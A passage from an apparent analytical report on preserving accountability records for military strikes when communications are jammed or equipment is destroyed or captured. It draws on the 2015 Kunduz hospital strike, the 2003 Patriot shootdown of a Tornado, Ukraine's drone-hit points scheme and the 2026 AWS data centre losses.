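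An officer checking whether most civilians have left a district can tolerate errors that would make an estimate for one building unusable. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a phone-tracking tool that the Israeli military used to monitor evacuation from parts of northern Gaza.

Sources quoted by the NZ Herald said the Israeli military's software also used image recognition on drone footage to count people. According to Kingsley, officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's known residents, but this could take more than an hour, and many officers lacked the time. Estimates from either method could look the same in the approval record, as a single number. The record therefore has to name the method, the sector, the pre-war number of residents, the share assumed to remain, the time of the phone data and any known network failure.

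The time of the estimate matters because the strike often came hours later. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. A timestamp on the approval alone would not reveal that delay, so the estimate needs its own timestamp.

Senior American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians. In its statement to the newspaper, the military did not address the model but said its methods complied with the law. Most of the soldiers and officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against the estimates.

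The Israeli military could not easily check the model either, because its reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Garlasco made a similar criticism of the Pentagon, saying it never compared predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that statistics on the effect of a single tool were generally not practical, because many other things influence civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual outcomes differed. Even an imperfect comparison would help, because if 30 of 100 strikes with an estimate of no casualties had killed civilians, a commander would know to distrust the next estimate of zero. A force can make that comparison only if it keeps the estimates, including those for strikes that nobody complained about.

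### Quick estimates and self-defence

When there is too little time for a full analysis, American forces may use a field estimate. It usually comes by voice from a forward observer, an aircrew member or a soldier who directs air attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode of CDE" (collateral damage estimation) that can increase risk. The approval chain should include a certified analyst, and the force should document the estimate for later review. Level 4 analysis, which considers the construction of nearby buildings, is usually not allowed in a field estimate.

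A unit that cannot reach its specialists may have no population table for the area and nobody to question its assumptions. It may also lack current no-strike data, like the crew that attacked a hospital at Kunduz in 2015. Its recorded estimate may then be one spoken word, "low", from which a reviewer cannot learn the distance, the weapon or the number of people assumed. Reading out the nine items in the invented record would take about 60 words, or 24 seconds at a normal speaking pace. A brigade that copies the tables to its own computer before an operation can also make a better estimate while the link is down.

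In self-defence there may be no estimate. Neither the American method nor the procedures in NATO doctrine limit the right of self-defence, and the NATO procedures do not apply to close combat. NATO doctrine also recognises a "combat engagement", an attack outside self-defence that is too urgent for the normal targeting process. These exceptions are necessary because soldiers under fire can't always stop to make an estimate. The law still limits the force they may use, so they need some idea of who else might be hurt.

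A reviewer who finds no estimate cannot tell whether the rules didn't require one, the staff had no time to make one, or somebody lost it. When nobody made an estimate, the approval record should therefore say so and explain why. It should also state who declared self-defence, what the threat was, and whether anyone had seen civilians. The self-defence label alone is weak evidence, as the German colonel's false declaration at Kunduz in 2009 showed.

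The Mosul strike also shows that staff can sometimes assess collateral damage during a firefight. The snipers were shooting at Iraqi soldiers, but staff in Erbil reviewed past reports of civilians in the area and chose a weapon and fuse to limit the damage. In the invented strike, the drone watched Building 14 for seven minutes before the software recommended attacking it, and the officer took another four to approve the attack. If the officer later said that the brigade had fired in self-defence and had no time for an estimate, a reviewer would want to know what threat appeared during those 11 minutes.

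## Keeping records while communications are jammed

Jamming blocks transmission, but a computer can still record information in its own storage. In the invented strike, the command vehicle lost its link to headquarters at 13:50, but its computer could still save the recommendation, the estimate and the approval. If the vehicle had survived, it could have sent the approval record when the link returned at 14:40, only 34 minutes late.

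Communication and recording can fail independently. The early version of the Army's NGC2 system connected its users but did not log what they did. On the American gunship that attacked a hospital at Kunduz, the data link failed but the recorder kept running.

### The gunship at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF). American investigators found at least 30 dead, and MSF later counted 42. The crew believed they were attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital.

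According to General John Campbell's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), the gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, and the crew left without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. This was not unusual, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides, because crews expected to receive more information electronically on the way. But the satellite system that carried the data failed after take-off because of faulty equipment, not jamming. Like a jammed unit, the crew could no longer send video or exchange email and text messages, although they could still speak by radio and satellite. The air controller, the soldier on the ground who directed the aircraft, also had a broken video receiver.

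Near Kunduz, the crew thought somebody had fired a missile at them, so they moved about eight miles away. From that distance, the correct coordinates for the intended building led their sensors to an open field. They asked for a physical description and picked the nearest large building that matched, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates pointed to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no weapons before they fired.

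The investigators had good records of much of this. In *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation*, Brian Cox, a former US Army lawyer who has studied the case at length, lists detailed transcripts of radio calls, video from the aircraft's own recorder, and a log of messages from headquarters to the ground unit. None of these records depended on the gunship's data link. Investigators also interviewed more than 65 witnesses (CENTCOM, 2016).

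There was no direct record of the description that Afghan soldiers gave of the target. It passed by telephone and through an interpreter to the American ground commander, and the air controller then relayed it to the crew. The commander later remembered "a long T-shaped building" in a walled compound, with an arched gate facing north. He could not recall the name of the Afghan soldier he had dealt with, and he did not know who had been on the other end of the telephone. Even with a better satellite link, someone on the ground would have had to record the conversation or write down the description, the time and the name of the person who gave it.

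The radio transcripts also show that crew members later misremembered the controller's words. He told the crew that the Taliban held the compound, "so those 9 PAX are hostile" ("PAX" means people). In later sworn statements, crew members said he had told them that the people were "declared hostile". Under American rules, troops may attack a "declared hostile force" without seeing it do anything threatening, but only certain authorities can make that declaration, and the controller was not one of them.

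Cox, one critic of the official investigation, argues that confusion over the word "hostile" contributed more to the attack than anything else. Others may weigh the causes differently, but a reviewer with only the sworn statements could have concluded that the controller had claimed authority he did not have.

### The warning calls

The following timeline combines Campbell's account with the details that Cox takes from the investigation report.

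| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:07 | The crew tell headquarters at Bagram that they are about to fire, and give the hospital's coordinates |
| 2:08 | The attack begins |
| 2:19 | An MSF official calls to report that the hospital is under attack |
| 2:33 | The officer who took the call tells the operations room, "You're hitting the Trauma Center" |
| 2:37 | The gunship fires its last round |
| 2:38 | Headquarters calls for a ceasefire |

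Headquarters had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed that the target's coordinates matched the hospital's. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, headquarters acknowledged the call that the gunship was about to fire. Someone reading a log that showed only "call acknowledged" could therefore conclude that headquarters had checked the target.

The gunship went on firing for 18 minutes after the first warning. The officer who had taken the call spent 14 of those minutes working out which aircraft was responsible. In a sworn statement, a man Cox believes was the chief of operations said his first reaction was to do nothing, because he didn't know what was happening on the ground and gave commanders there the benefit of the doubt about self-defence.

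CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. Campbell says the aircraft had already stopped firing when the commanders realised their mistake. Whether the warnings ended the attack or came too late therefore depends on a difference of one minute. To settle such a question, an investigator needs to know how accurate each clock was, which a later section covers.

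The accounts differ much more on how long the attack lasted. The investigation put it at 30 minutes and 8 seconds, while MSF maintained that it lasted more than an hour (Red River Radio, 2016). MSF's internal review put the end as late as 3:15, which would mean that the firing continued for 56 minutes after the first call. When the investigation's report came out, MSF publicly asked the military to explain the difference (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Cox has no adequate explanation and says he would welcome the chance to examine MSF's data.

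A clock set to the wrong time cannot explain the gap, because it would shift the start and end by the same amount. The official figure is better supported because investigators had recordings made during the attack, but those recordings belong to the force that carried it out. An independent examiner could compare the original video and its timestamps with the charity's telephone records and witness accounts.

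### How much the lost link mattered

General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, told reporters that the failed radio would have informed the crew of no-strike areas and let them send a picture to the ground, according to Defense Daily. Campbell said the loss of video and messages had added to the confusion at headquarters, but he listed it among failures that contributed to the incident and did not cause the strike. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) put more weight on the crew, who became disoriented, ignored the rules of engagement and did not listen to a warning. Cox does not consider the communications problems a significant factor in the targeting error.

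Cox is right that a working data link would not necessarily have saved the hospital. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list when it received the coordinates by voice, and still missed the match. The crew could also have asked for more information by radio. But they lacked the list partly because they had expected to receive it in flight, so the link's failure removed one chance to catch the error.

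The military's remedy makes sense on either view. CENTCOM says aircraft systems now carry the no-strike list before take-off, so they rely less on communications afterwards.

Reviewers also need the log to record when each communication link failed, which others still worked, and what information failed to arrive. "Communications degraded" would be a poor description of the Kunduz strike, because it would hide that the crew could still talk to headquarters.

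### Storing first and sending later

Store and forward means keeping data locally and sending it when a link becomes available. The Bundle Protocol is a standard for doing this. Engineers developed its approach partly for spacecraft, which can lose contact for hours when a planet blocks their signals. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the current version, *Bundle Protocol Version 7*, in 2022.

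The protocol packs data into units called bundles. A computer that cannot reach the next computer on the route holds the bundle and tries again later. If the command vehicle can reach headquarters only through a second vehicle, it can pass a bundle to that vehicle, which keeps it until headquarters comes into reach. The two vehicles and headquarters do not all have to be in contact at the same time.

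A targeting system could use the protocol in four steps.

1. **Write locally before acting.** The software saves the approval to permanent storage and only then sends the order to the drone. Otherwise a power cut between the two actions could leave an order with no approval behind it. Saving has to mean more than placing the data in working memory, which a computer loses when its power fails.
2. **Queue by priority.** The software puts short, important records ahead of video. Version 6 of the protocol had three priority levels, but version 7 has no priority field in its main header, so the army's engineers would have to add their own rule.
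3. **Send in fragments.** The software can cut a large file into pieces, each marked with its position in the original. If the link drops, the sender repeats only the missing pieces, and the receiver can put them together in any order.
4. **Delete only after confirmed receipt.** Headquarters saves the record, computes its hash and sends that back. The vehicle compares the hash with its own before it treats the record as safe to delete.

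The first step fails if the disk is full or broken, and software that blocked every order without a saved record could then stop a brigade from defending itself. A better design would warn the officer, allow the order, and prompt the officer to record it on paper. It should also reserve disk space for decision records so that video cannot take it all.

The fourth step needs some care with the settings. Version 7 can report that a bundle has reached its destination, but the standard requires these reports to be off by default because they could overload a network. An army that installed the protocol with its default settings would therefore get no confirmation from headquarters. Version 6 also let a relay formally take custody of a bundle, after which the previous holder could delete its copy. Version 7 moved that function out of the main standard, but confirmation from the next vehicle wouldn't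 be enough anyway, because an attack could destroy that vehicle before it forwards the record.

Each bundle also has a lifetime, after which computers on the route may delete it. A short lifetime suits a weather report, which soon becomes useless. But if a designer gave the approval record in the invented example a lifetime of 30 minutes, it would expire at 14:36, four minutes before the link returned. An accountability record should have a lifetime of months, and the original should stay in the log whatever happens to the bundle.

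Limited storage rarely justifies deleting anything during a short outage, because a one-terabyte disk can hold about 46 days of continuous video at two megabits per second.

### What to send first

Suppose the brigade's only link carries 2,400 bits per second. A 400-byte decision record would take about 1.3 seconds to send. Ten minutes of video recorded at two megabits per second would take nearly six days.

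| Item | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 400 bytes | 1.3 seconds |
| Collateral damage estimate | 2 kilobytes | 7 seconds |
| Text of the recommendation record | 20 kilobytes | 67 seconds |
| One still from the video | 50 kilobytes | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Ten screenshots | 5 megabytes | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Ten minutes of video | 150 megabytes | 5 days 19 hours |

These times leave out headers, encryption and error correction, which could double the size of a very short record. Even so, 2.7 seconds is a short time.

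The choice of what to send first depends on how long each item makes the others wait. If the decision record goes first, the video waits 1.3 seconds. If the video goes first, the decision record waits nearly six days. In general, item A should go before item B if

*value of A ÷ time to send A > value of B ÷ time to send B*

where value means how much a review would suffer for each second the item is late. By this rule the video would have to be 375,000 times as valuable as the decision record to go first. Nobody can measure the value of a record that precisely, but no plausible estimate would reverse the order.

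Three hashes, which identify the recommendation record, the video and the no-strike list, take up 96 of the 400 bytes. The other 304 bytes have room for about 50 words of text, enough for the target's coordinates, the time, the approver, the authority, the weapon, the expected casualties, and whether anyone objected.

If the jamming had lifted for 30 seconds at 14:15, the link could have carried 9,000 bytes. The decision record and the estimate would have taken eight seconds, leaving 22 seconds to send about a third of the recommendation record. The software should therefore put the output, warnings and version numbers at the front of that record and the patrol reports at the back. When an attack destroyed the vehicle ten minutes later, headquarters would still have known who approved the strike and how many casualties that officer expected. It could also have used the hash to recognise a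 copy of the video if one turned up.

If the first 30 seconds had gone to the video, headquarters would have received less than four hundredths of a second of it.

The order in which records are sent should change with circumstances. Once headquarters confirms a record, sending it again has almost no value. A file that exists only in the command vehicle is more urgent than one the drone also holds. Incoming warnings should go ahead of all these records, since a correction to the no-strike list might still prevent a death. A new 100-byte entry on that list takes a third of a second to transmit.

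Calls for medical help and orders to units in contact should also be sent before records. But if records always go last, a busy unit may never send them. Reserving a twentieth of the link for records would give them 120 bits per second, enough to send a decision record in 27 seconds. Most units could spare this capacity, but a commander must be able to suspend the reservation.

### When transmitting puts the unit in danger

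A radio transmission can reveal a unit's location. An enemy with receivers in two places can take a bearing from each and find the transmitter where the bearings cross. Soldiers could reasonably object that nobody should risk a crew's lives to improve an investigator's records.

That objection rules out requiring every record to be sent at once. It is weaker against keeping records, which need not involve any transmission, and against sending them when a unit is already transmitting. The brigade in the invented strike was using a short-range link to its drone, and the software could attach a 400-byte record to a message it had to send anyway. Even so, an extra second of transmission adds some risk, and the enemy can still locate a short burst, though less easily than a long one. The enemy might also learn to recognise the pattern if the software sent a record after every strike.

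To send the record, the unit can wait until it has moved, use an antenna some distance from its vehicles, or use a cable. It can also give a driver the record on a memory card. If the drive takes an hour, a card with ten minutes of video averages about 333,000 bits per second, almost 140 times as fast as the slow link. The card needs encryption because the driver may be captured.

The local commander should decide when to transmit. If that commander orders radio silence, the log should record who ordered it, when it began and when it ended. Without that entry, a reviewer might mistake the silence for jamming or suspect that someone had withheld the record.

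### Authority given before the link fails

A brigade that expects jamming needs to know in advance what it may do without asking. The written delegation for the invented strike might read as follows.

> This is Order 31, issued at 09:00. If the brigade has had no contact with headquarters for ten minutes, the duty operations officer may approve planned strikes inside the brigade's area that are estimated to cause up to ten civilian casualties. Strikes on objects on the no-strike list still require headquarters' approval. This order ends at 18:00 or when contact returns.

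The approval record would then refer to Order 31 and add "no contact since 13:50; calls at 13:52 and 14:00 unanswered". At 14:06 the brigade had been out of contact for 16 minutes, the estimate was three casualties, and the order was valid for almost four more hours. A reviewer can compare each of these facts with the order. The order should also name a deputy, because the duty officer may be killed.

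Headquarters needs its own copy of the order and a record of any later changes to it. Suppose a general cancelled the order at 13:58, but jamming kept the cancellation from reaching the brigade. The officer who approved the strike would have acted on the last order they had received. If headquarters recorded only the cancellation, that officer would appear to have acted without authority. The headquarters log must therefore also show when staff tried to send the cancellation and that they received no acknowledgement.

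Authority can easily become unclear even when people can talk, as it did at Kunduz. Campbell reported that the ground commander lacked the authority, in the circumstances, to direct the crew to attack. Cox explains that the controller had described the strike as self-defence, which required no approval from a higher headquarters. The commander wanted the aircraft to protect Afghan troops on their way to the target, but those troops were not under fire from the hospital. A record that listed "self-defence" without naming the troops the strike was meant to defend would hide this misunderstanding.

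Commanders may use the threat of jamming to justify very broad delegations. If an order allowed any officer to approve any strike whenever a radio failed, almost every approval would look proper. The person who signed such an order also made a decision, so a reviewer should examine the order's limits as closely as the individual strike.

### Which no-strike list the unit had

Responsibility for an attack on a protected building may fall on different people depending on whether the building was not on the no-strike list, was on a version that the unit did not have, or was on the unit's own copy but nobody checked. A reviewer has to determine which of these happened.

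Two of these occurred at Kunduz. The charity had sent its coordinates on 29 September, four days before the attack, and the hospital was correctly on the American list. The aircrew had no ready access to that list, and headquarters had access but did not check the target against it. Campbell also found that the force had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

A cut-off unit should therefore record the result of any check and the version of the list it held. In the invented strike, the vehicle's copy dated from 13:48. If headquarters added Building 14 at 13:53, the brigade's record would show that the officer could not have seen the new entry. The headquarters log would show who had tried to warn the brigade.

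Even a list loaded in advance starts to go out of date as soon as the link fails. Civilians may take shelter in a school that was empty that morning. The software could show the age of the list beside each recommendation and save what it showed. A commander could also set a maximum age for the list, such as 24 hours, after which planned strikes need an additional check by drone or by people on the ground.

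### A Patriot battery without its communications equipment

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying directly at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

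The battery had been among the first to deploy, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links, so they lacked the wider picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, and it listed the battery's isolated operation as a contributory factor.

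Besides the missing equipment, it blamed overly broad criteria for classifying a missile, training that had not prepared the crew well for false alarms, and the probable failure of the aircraft's own identification equipment. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification method. With only a minute to decide, the crew might have fired even if all their radios had worked.

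The information existed elsewhere while the crew decided whether to fire. No jamming was involved, and there was no lost message that someone could have resent later. To reconstruct what the crew could have known, an investigator would need the firing battery's log, the neighbouring battery's log of what it relayed, and the air picture at battalion headquarters. The firing battery's log alone could show an apparent missile and no identification reply, making the decision to fire look better supported than it was.

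A record from before the engagement could help a reviewer judge who was responsible, even though store and forward would not have helped this crew. Someone had accepted the risk of operating without normal equipment before the Tornado appeared on the radar. A unit that begins operations in that condition should record what equipment is missing, which information it cannot receive, and who agreed that it could operate without it.

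## Keeping records when equipment is destroyed or captured

Records on a destroyed machine survive only if somebody protected its storage or copied the contents beforehand. The best method depends on which machine the force loses.

| What the force loses | Records that go with it | Where other records may survive |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that destroys itself, such as a one-way drone | Video and flight data it did not send, and any choices its software made in the last seconds | The pilot's control station, or another drone that was watching |
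| A control station or command post | The recommendation, the casualty estimate, the approval and the screenshots | The drone, other vehicles, and whatever headquarters had already received |
| A regional server | Months of records from many units, with the old target lists needed to interpret them | Backups in another region, and units that kept their originals |

A force knows in advance that it will lose a one-way weapon, so it can always plan how to preserve the weapon's records. An attack on a command post may come without warning, destroying records and killing witnesses. Losing a server can undermine the review of a strike that happened months earlier and far away.

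The drone in the invented strike fired a missile, so it could still return with its video. A one-way drone would have exploded at 14:11, destroying the memory that held the video.

### One-way drones in Ukraine

The small one-way drones common in Ukraine send live video to a pilot, who uses it to steer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026) describes an attack in April by Ukraine's Spartan Brigade. The drone's video showed a Russian soldier throwing his hands above his head and starting to run before the feed cut out. A surveillance drone filmed his body afterwards.

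The brigade submitted both videos to Army of Drones Bonus, a government scheme in which units earn points for hits and exchange them for equipment. Units must support each claim with at least two videos. The attack drone's video survives because it reached the pilot before the explosion, and the other drone records the result.

The scheme confirmed 200,218 hits in June 2026, almost twice the January total, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Units log hits in DELTA, the military's shared battlefield software. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes analysts in Kyiv who check the uploaded videos. A fund under a different ministry verifies each result, according to *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*, so units do not approve their own claims.

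This is good evidence that a force under constant attack can keep video from weapons that are destroyed in use. But the scheme exists to count and reward hits. A strike on the wrong house earns no points, so the unit has little reason to upload the video, even if the pilot's control station recorded it. One soldier also complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, so a video in the system may not show which unit made the attack.

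Investigators may also need to answer questions that the points scheme does not cover. Someone reviewing the Spartan Brigade's video might want to know whether the soldier was trying to surrender, in which case the law would have protected him, or was just frightened. The newspaper described his reaction as panic. The reviewer would need the whole recording to judge, because a still of his raised hands would not show that he ran.

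A caption can be wrong even when the video is genuine. In August 2026, Russian military channels celebrated footage that they said showed the "elimination" of enemy forces. Bellini (2026) reports in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target* that independent monitors realised it showed a one-way drone attacking a young civilian.

Some drones fly too far to send live video. NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, puts the limit for the Orlan, a Russian reconnaissance drone, at 100 to 120 kilometres. If a one-way drone flies beyond its link, its pictures are lost with it, so the launch crew should save the coordinates, target image and software version loaded into it. If software steers a drone for the last few seconds, the control station should save the time the pilot handed over control and the image from that moment, because the images the software used afterwards may never be recovered.

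Two one-minute videos for each hit in June, at two megabits per second, would total about six terabytes. A 400-byte decision record for each of the 200,218 hits would total only 80 megabytes. Every brigade could carry the whole month's records on a cheap memory card.

In early 2026, a new DELTA module replaced two paper report forms. The change gets information to headquarters sooner and saves tired soldiers some work, but it also removes a copy that did not depend on the central system.

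### Memory built to survive a crash

Airliners carry recorders whose memory is meant to survive even if the aircraft is destroyed. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, sets out the usual tests for these recorders in its document ED-112A.

| Danger | Test |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | A 227-kilogram weight, dropped from three metres onto a steel pin about six millimetres wide |
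| Fire | 1,100°C for one hour, and separately 260°C for ten hours |
| Deep water | The pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres |

The approach works well in crashes. In 2011, searchers recovered the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from about 3,900 metres under the Atlantic, almost two years after the crash, and investigators could still read them.

These tests do not cover a direct hit by a weapon. The falling weight delivers about 6,700 joules. A ten-gram shell fragment travelling at 1,200 metres a second carries about 7,200 joules, and one shell throws out many fragments. Burning fuel and ammunition may also keep a vehicle hot for more than an hour. Protected memory would still make records more likely to survive a near miss, especially if engineers mounted it low in the vehicle and away from the fuel.

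Aircraft recorders are poorly suited to small drones. They weigh several kilograms, more than many one-way drones, and cost far more. If a recorder survived the explosion, it would usually be in enemy-controlled territory.

Some F/A-18 fighters carry an ejectable recorder, which breaks away from the aircraft before or during a crash. It can float and has a radio beacon to help searchers find it. A command vehicle could carry something similar, but the beacon would also guide enemy soldiers to it. A removable disk that the crew can take with them is much cheaper, but it helps only if somebody gets out with it.

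### A last message before impact

After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a rule on distress tracking. New large airliners must detect signs of danger, such as a loss of thrust from all engines, and then transmit information about their position at least once a minute, so that searchers can locate a crash site to within six nautical miles. Most of the flight data stays in the aircraft's recorder.

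A command vehicle could do much the same when a sensor detects an incoming drone or the crew press a button. A drone one kilometre away, flying at 150 kilometres an hour, would arrive in 24 seconds. Even a link of 2,400 bits per second could send 18 decision records of 400 bytes each in that time. The message should also list which units hold copies of the larger files, so that investigators know where to look.

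But a shell may arrive without warning, and the first explosion may cut the antenna cable before a last message can be sent. In the invented strike, the approval was already 19 minutes old when the attack came, so waiting for danger before copying it would have needlessly risked losing it. A last message makes more sense for records created since the previous copy.

An alarm that reacts to every nearby explosion will keep the vehicle transmitting and may reveal its position, so the commander needs a way to switch the alarm off.

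### Copies held by nearby units

The brigade's short-range link still worked during the jamming, so the software could have copied the approval to the drone and to nearby vehicles within seconds of 14:06.

Suppose each holder has a 0.3 probability of being lost before anyone can collect its data, and that each loss is independent of the others. With *n* full copies, the chance that at least one survives is

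*1 − 0.3ⁿ*

A single copy therefore survives with probability 0.70. With two copies, the probability that at least one survives is 0.91. With five, the chance of losing them all is 0.3⁵, or about one in 410.

Five copies of a large video take up five times the space of one. Erasure coding needs less space because it turns the file into five pieces, each a third of the original size, and any three of them can restore it.

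A small example shows how this works. Suppose the file contains only the numbers 2, 1 and 3. The software uses them to define a curve, *y = 2 + x + 3x²*, and calculates its height at five points:

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 6 | 16 | 32 | 54 | 82 |

Each holder stores one point. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so any three holders can work out the curve and recover 2, 1 and 3, but two holders cannot.

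The file survives if three, four or five holders survive:

*(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84*

| Method | Storage needed, compared with the original | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 0.70 |
| Five pieces, any three of which restore the file | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| Two copies | 2 | 0.91 |
| Five copies | 5 | 0.998 |

Coding has limited value at this level of danger, because two full copies take up a fifth more space but fail only a little more than half as often as the coded file. If each holder had a 0.05 chance of loss, the coded file would fail about once in 860 cases and two copies once in 400. Coding therefore suits servers well behind the front better than vehicles close to it.

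Splitting a decision record into coded pieces saves little space. Five copies of a 400-byte record take up 2,000 bytes, while five coded pieces take up about 670. Saving 1,330 bytes does not justify a 16% chance of losing the record. Anyone who has one surviving copy can also use it immediately, whereas somebody holding one piece has to find two others. The software should send the whole record to every suitable machine in reach, since even 20 copies would take up only 8,000 bytes.

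The figures depend heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. Suppose all five holders travel in one convoy. An attack destroys the whole convoy with probability 0.2; otherwise, each vehicle has a 0.125 chance of being lost independently. Each vehicle's risk is still 0.3 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the chance that at least one of the five copies survives falls from 0.998 to 0.80. Two copies would do better, at 0.91, if one were in the convoy and the other with a unit elsewhere whose risk was independent.

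One copy of the records should leave the area as soon as possible, perhaps on a supply truck or a drone that lands at another site. The copies also need to be stored so that deleting one doesn't delete the others. If the software keeps five folders identical, deleting a file in one of them deletes it in all five.

### What the Gulf data centres lost

Losses at large data centres can be linked in the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents storage and computing power to companies and governments, divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies. *Now Open*, AWS's announcement of its Bahrain region, presented the region's three zones as a way for customers to meet their disaster-recovery requirements. Separate zones are reasonable protection against a fire or a power cut.

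In March 2026 Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. AWS (2026) gave the details in its public status updates. The company had designed its main storage service to withstand the total loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power on 1 March. About 17 hours after its first notice, AWS began reporting trouble in a second zone, and many attempts to store or retrieve data failed. Fortune (2026) quoted an outside expert who said that losing one data centre would matter little, but losing several in the same zone could cause serious problems.

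In Bahrain, the attacks disrupted a second zone in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore two sets of data:

- data that customers held only in one of the three UAE zones;
- data that customers held only in the Bahrain region, even if they had spread it across several zones there.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The company was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones.

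Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, calls this a permanent loss of customer data. That is accurate for anyone without a copy elsewhere, but most customers had moved their operations or restored them from backups. AWS has not said how much data it lost or whose. The US military also uses AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. No public evidence shows that targeting records were lost.

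AWS customers in Bahrain had several weeks between the first damage and the loss of the region, and AWS urged them to copy their data to other regions. Those who did so kept their data, but it was too late to copy it once the region went down. In September, the database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their systems in Bahrain could not move elsewhere or use backup and restore.

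A military archive needs at least one copy that the same attacks cannot reach. A small country may have to store that copy abroad, which can conflict with secrecy rules or with laws that require data to stay in the country. A friendly government could store an encrypted copy without being able to read it, but the key also has to survive. AWS listed its services for managing encryption keys and logging user activity among those disrupted in both regions.

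### Erasing evidence to protect secrets

Forces plan to erase or smash equipment they expect to lose, because captured storage can expose their sources and sensors. In April 2001 an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew destroyed what they could, but a later American review found that they had not destroyed everything. The two governments blamed each other for the collision, so any flight recordings the crew destroyed might also have been evidence.

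Overwriting a one-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes 83 minutes. A faster method is to encrypt the disk from the start and erase only the key, which may be 32 bytes long. If that was the only copy of the key, the evidence is as unrecoverable as if the whole disk had been overwritten.

A force can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the decryption key away from the vehicle. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one that can only encrypt data and one that decrypts it.

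1. Before the operation, headquarters creates the pair and gives the vehicle only the locking key.
2. The software encrypts each finished record and deletes the readable version when the staff no longer need it.
3. The vehicle gives copies of the encrypted record to other units.
4. After the operation, headquarters unlocks whichever copy survives.

An enemy who captured the vehicle could not read the archive, even by threatening the crew, because no crew member would have the key. The crew would therefore have little reason to erase the archive.

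An emergency erasure would still have to include the data in use. Maps, target lists and recent video must be readable while the system runs, because the software cannot recommend a target without reading them. The vehicle should keep this working data separate from the archive, so that the erasure leaves the archive intact. Any record that the software has not yet finished and encrypted would be lost with the working data.

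If the enemy captures the only copy of a record, the unit loses it even if it is encrypted. The enemy can also store the encrypted files and try to decrypt them years later. Even if the contents stay secret, the number and timing of the files may reveal how many strikes the unit approved.

The hardest problem is deciding who holds the key that unlocks the archive. If headquarters loses it, nobody can read the record, even if all five copies survive. If headquarters keeps it, the force under investigation can refuse to unlock the record or claim that the key no longer exists. The method behind the five coded pieces can also divide a key among five custodians, such as a military court, an inspector general and three other offices, so that any three can unlock the archive even if the other two refuse. With the right version of the method, any two custodians together learn nothing about the key.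 But if all five answer to the same minister, an order from that minister could still keep the record closed.

Crews also need a way to record an erasure, because somebody could destroy awkward evidence and blame the threat of capture. Suppose enemy soldiers had reached the brigade's command vehicle at 14:25 instead of shelling it. Before leaving, the crew could have sent another vehicle a short entry: "14:23, working data erased on the duty officer's order, enemy 300 metres away, encrypted archive left in place." An investigator could check the entry against the brigade's radio traffic and the positions of its other vehicles.

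## Showing that records are unaltered, complete and in order

Suppose a copy of the brigade's log survives on a neighbouring vehicle. By the time an investigator opens it, several people may have had the chance to change it, including officers whose conduct it describes. The investigator needs to check that the records are unaltered, complete and in order, which are three separate properties that people often confuse.

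| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the invented strike |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Every entry is as the software wrote it | Someone changes the casualty estimate |
| Complete | Every event that the log should cover has an entry | A warning at 14:04 has no entry |
| In order | The entries show the sequence in which events happened | The approval appears to come before the jamming |

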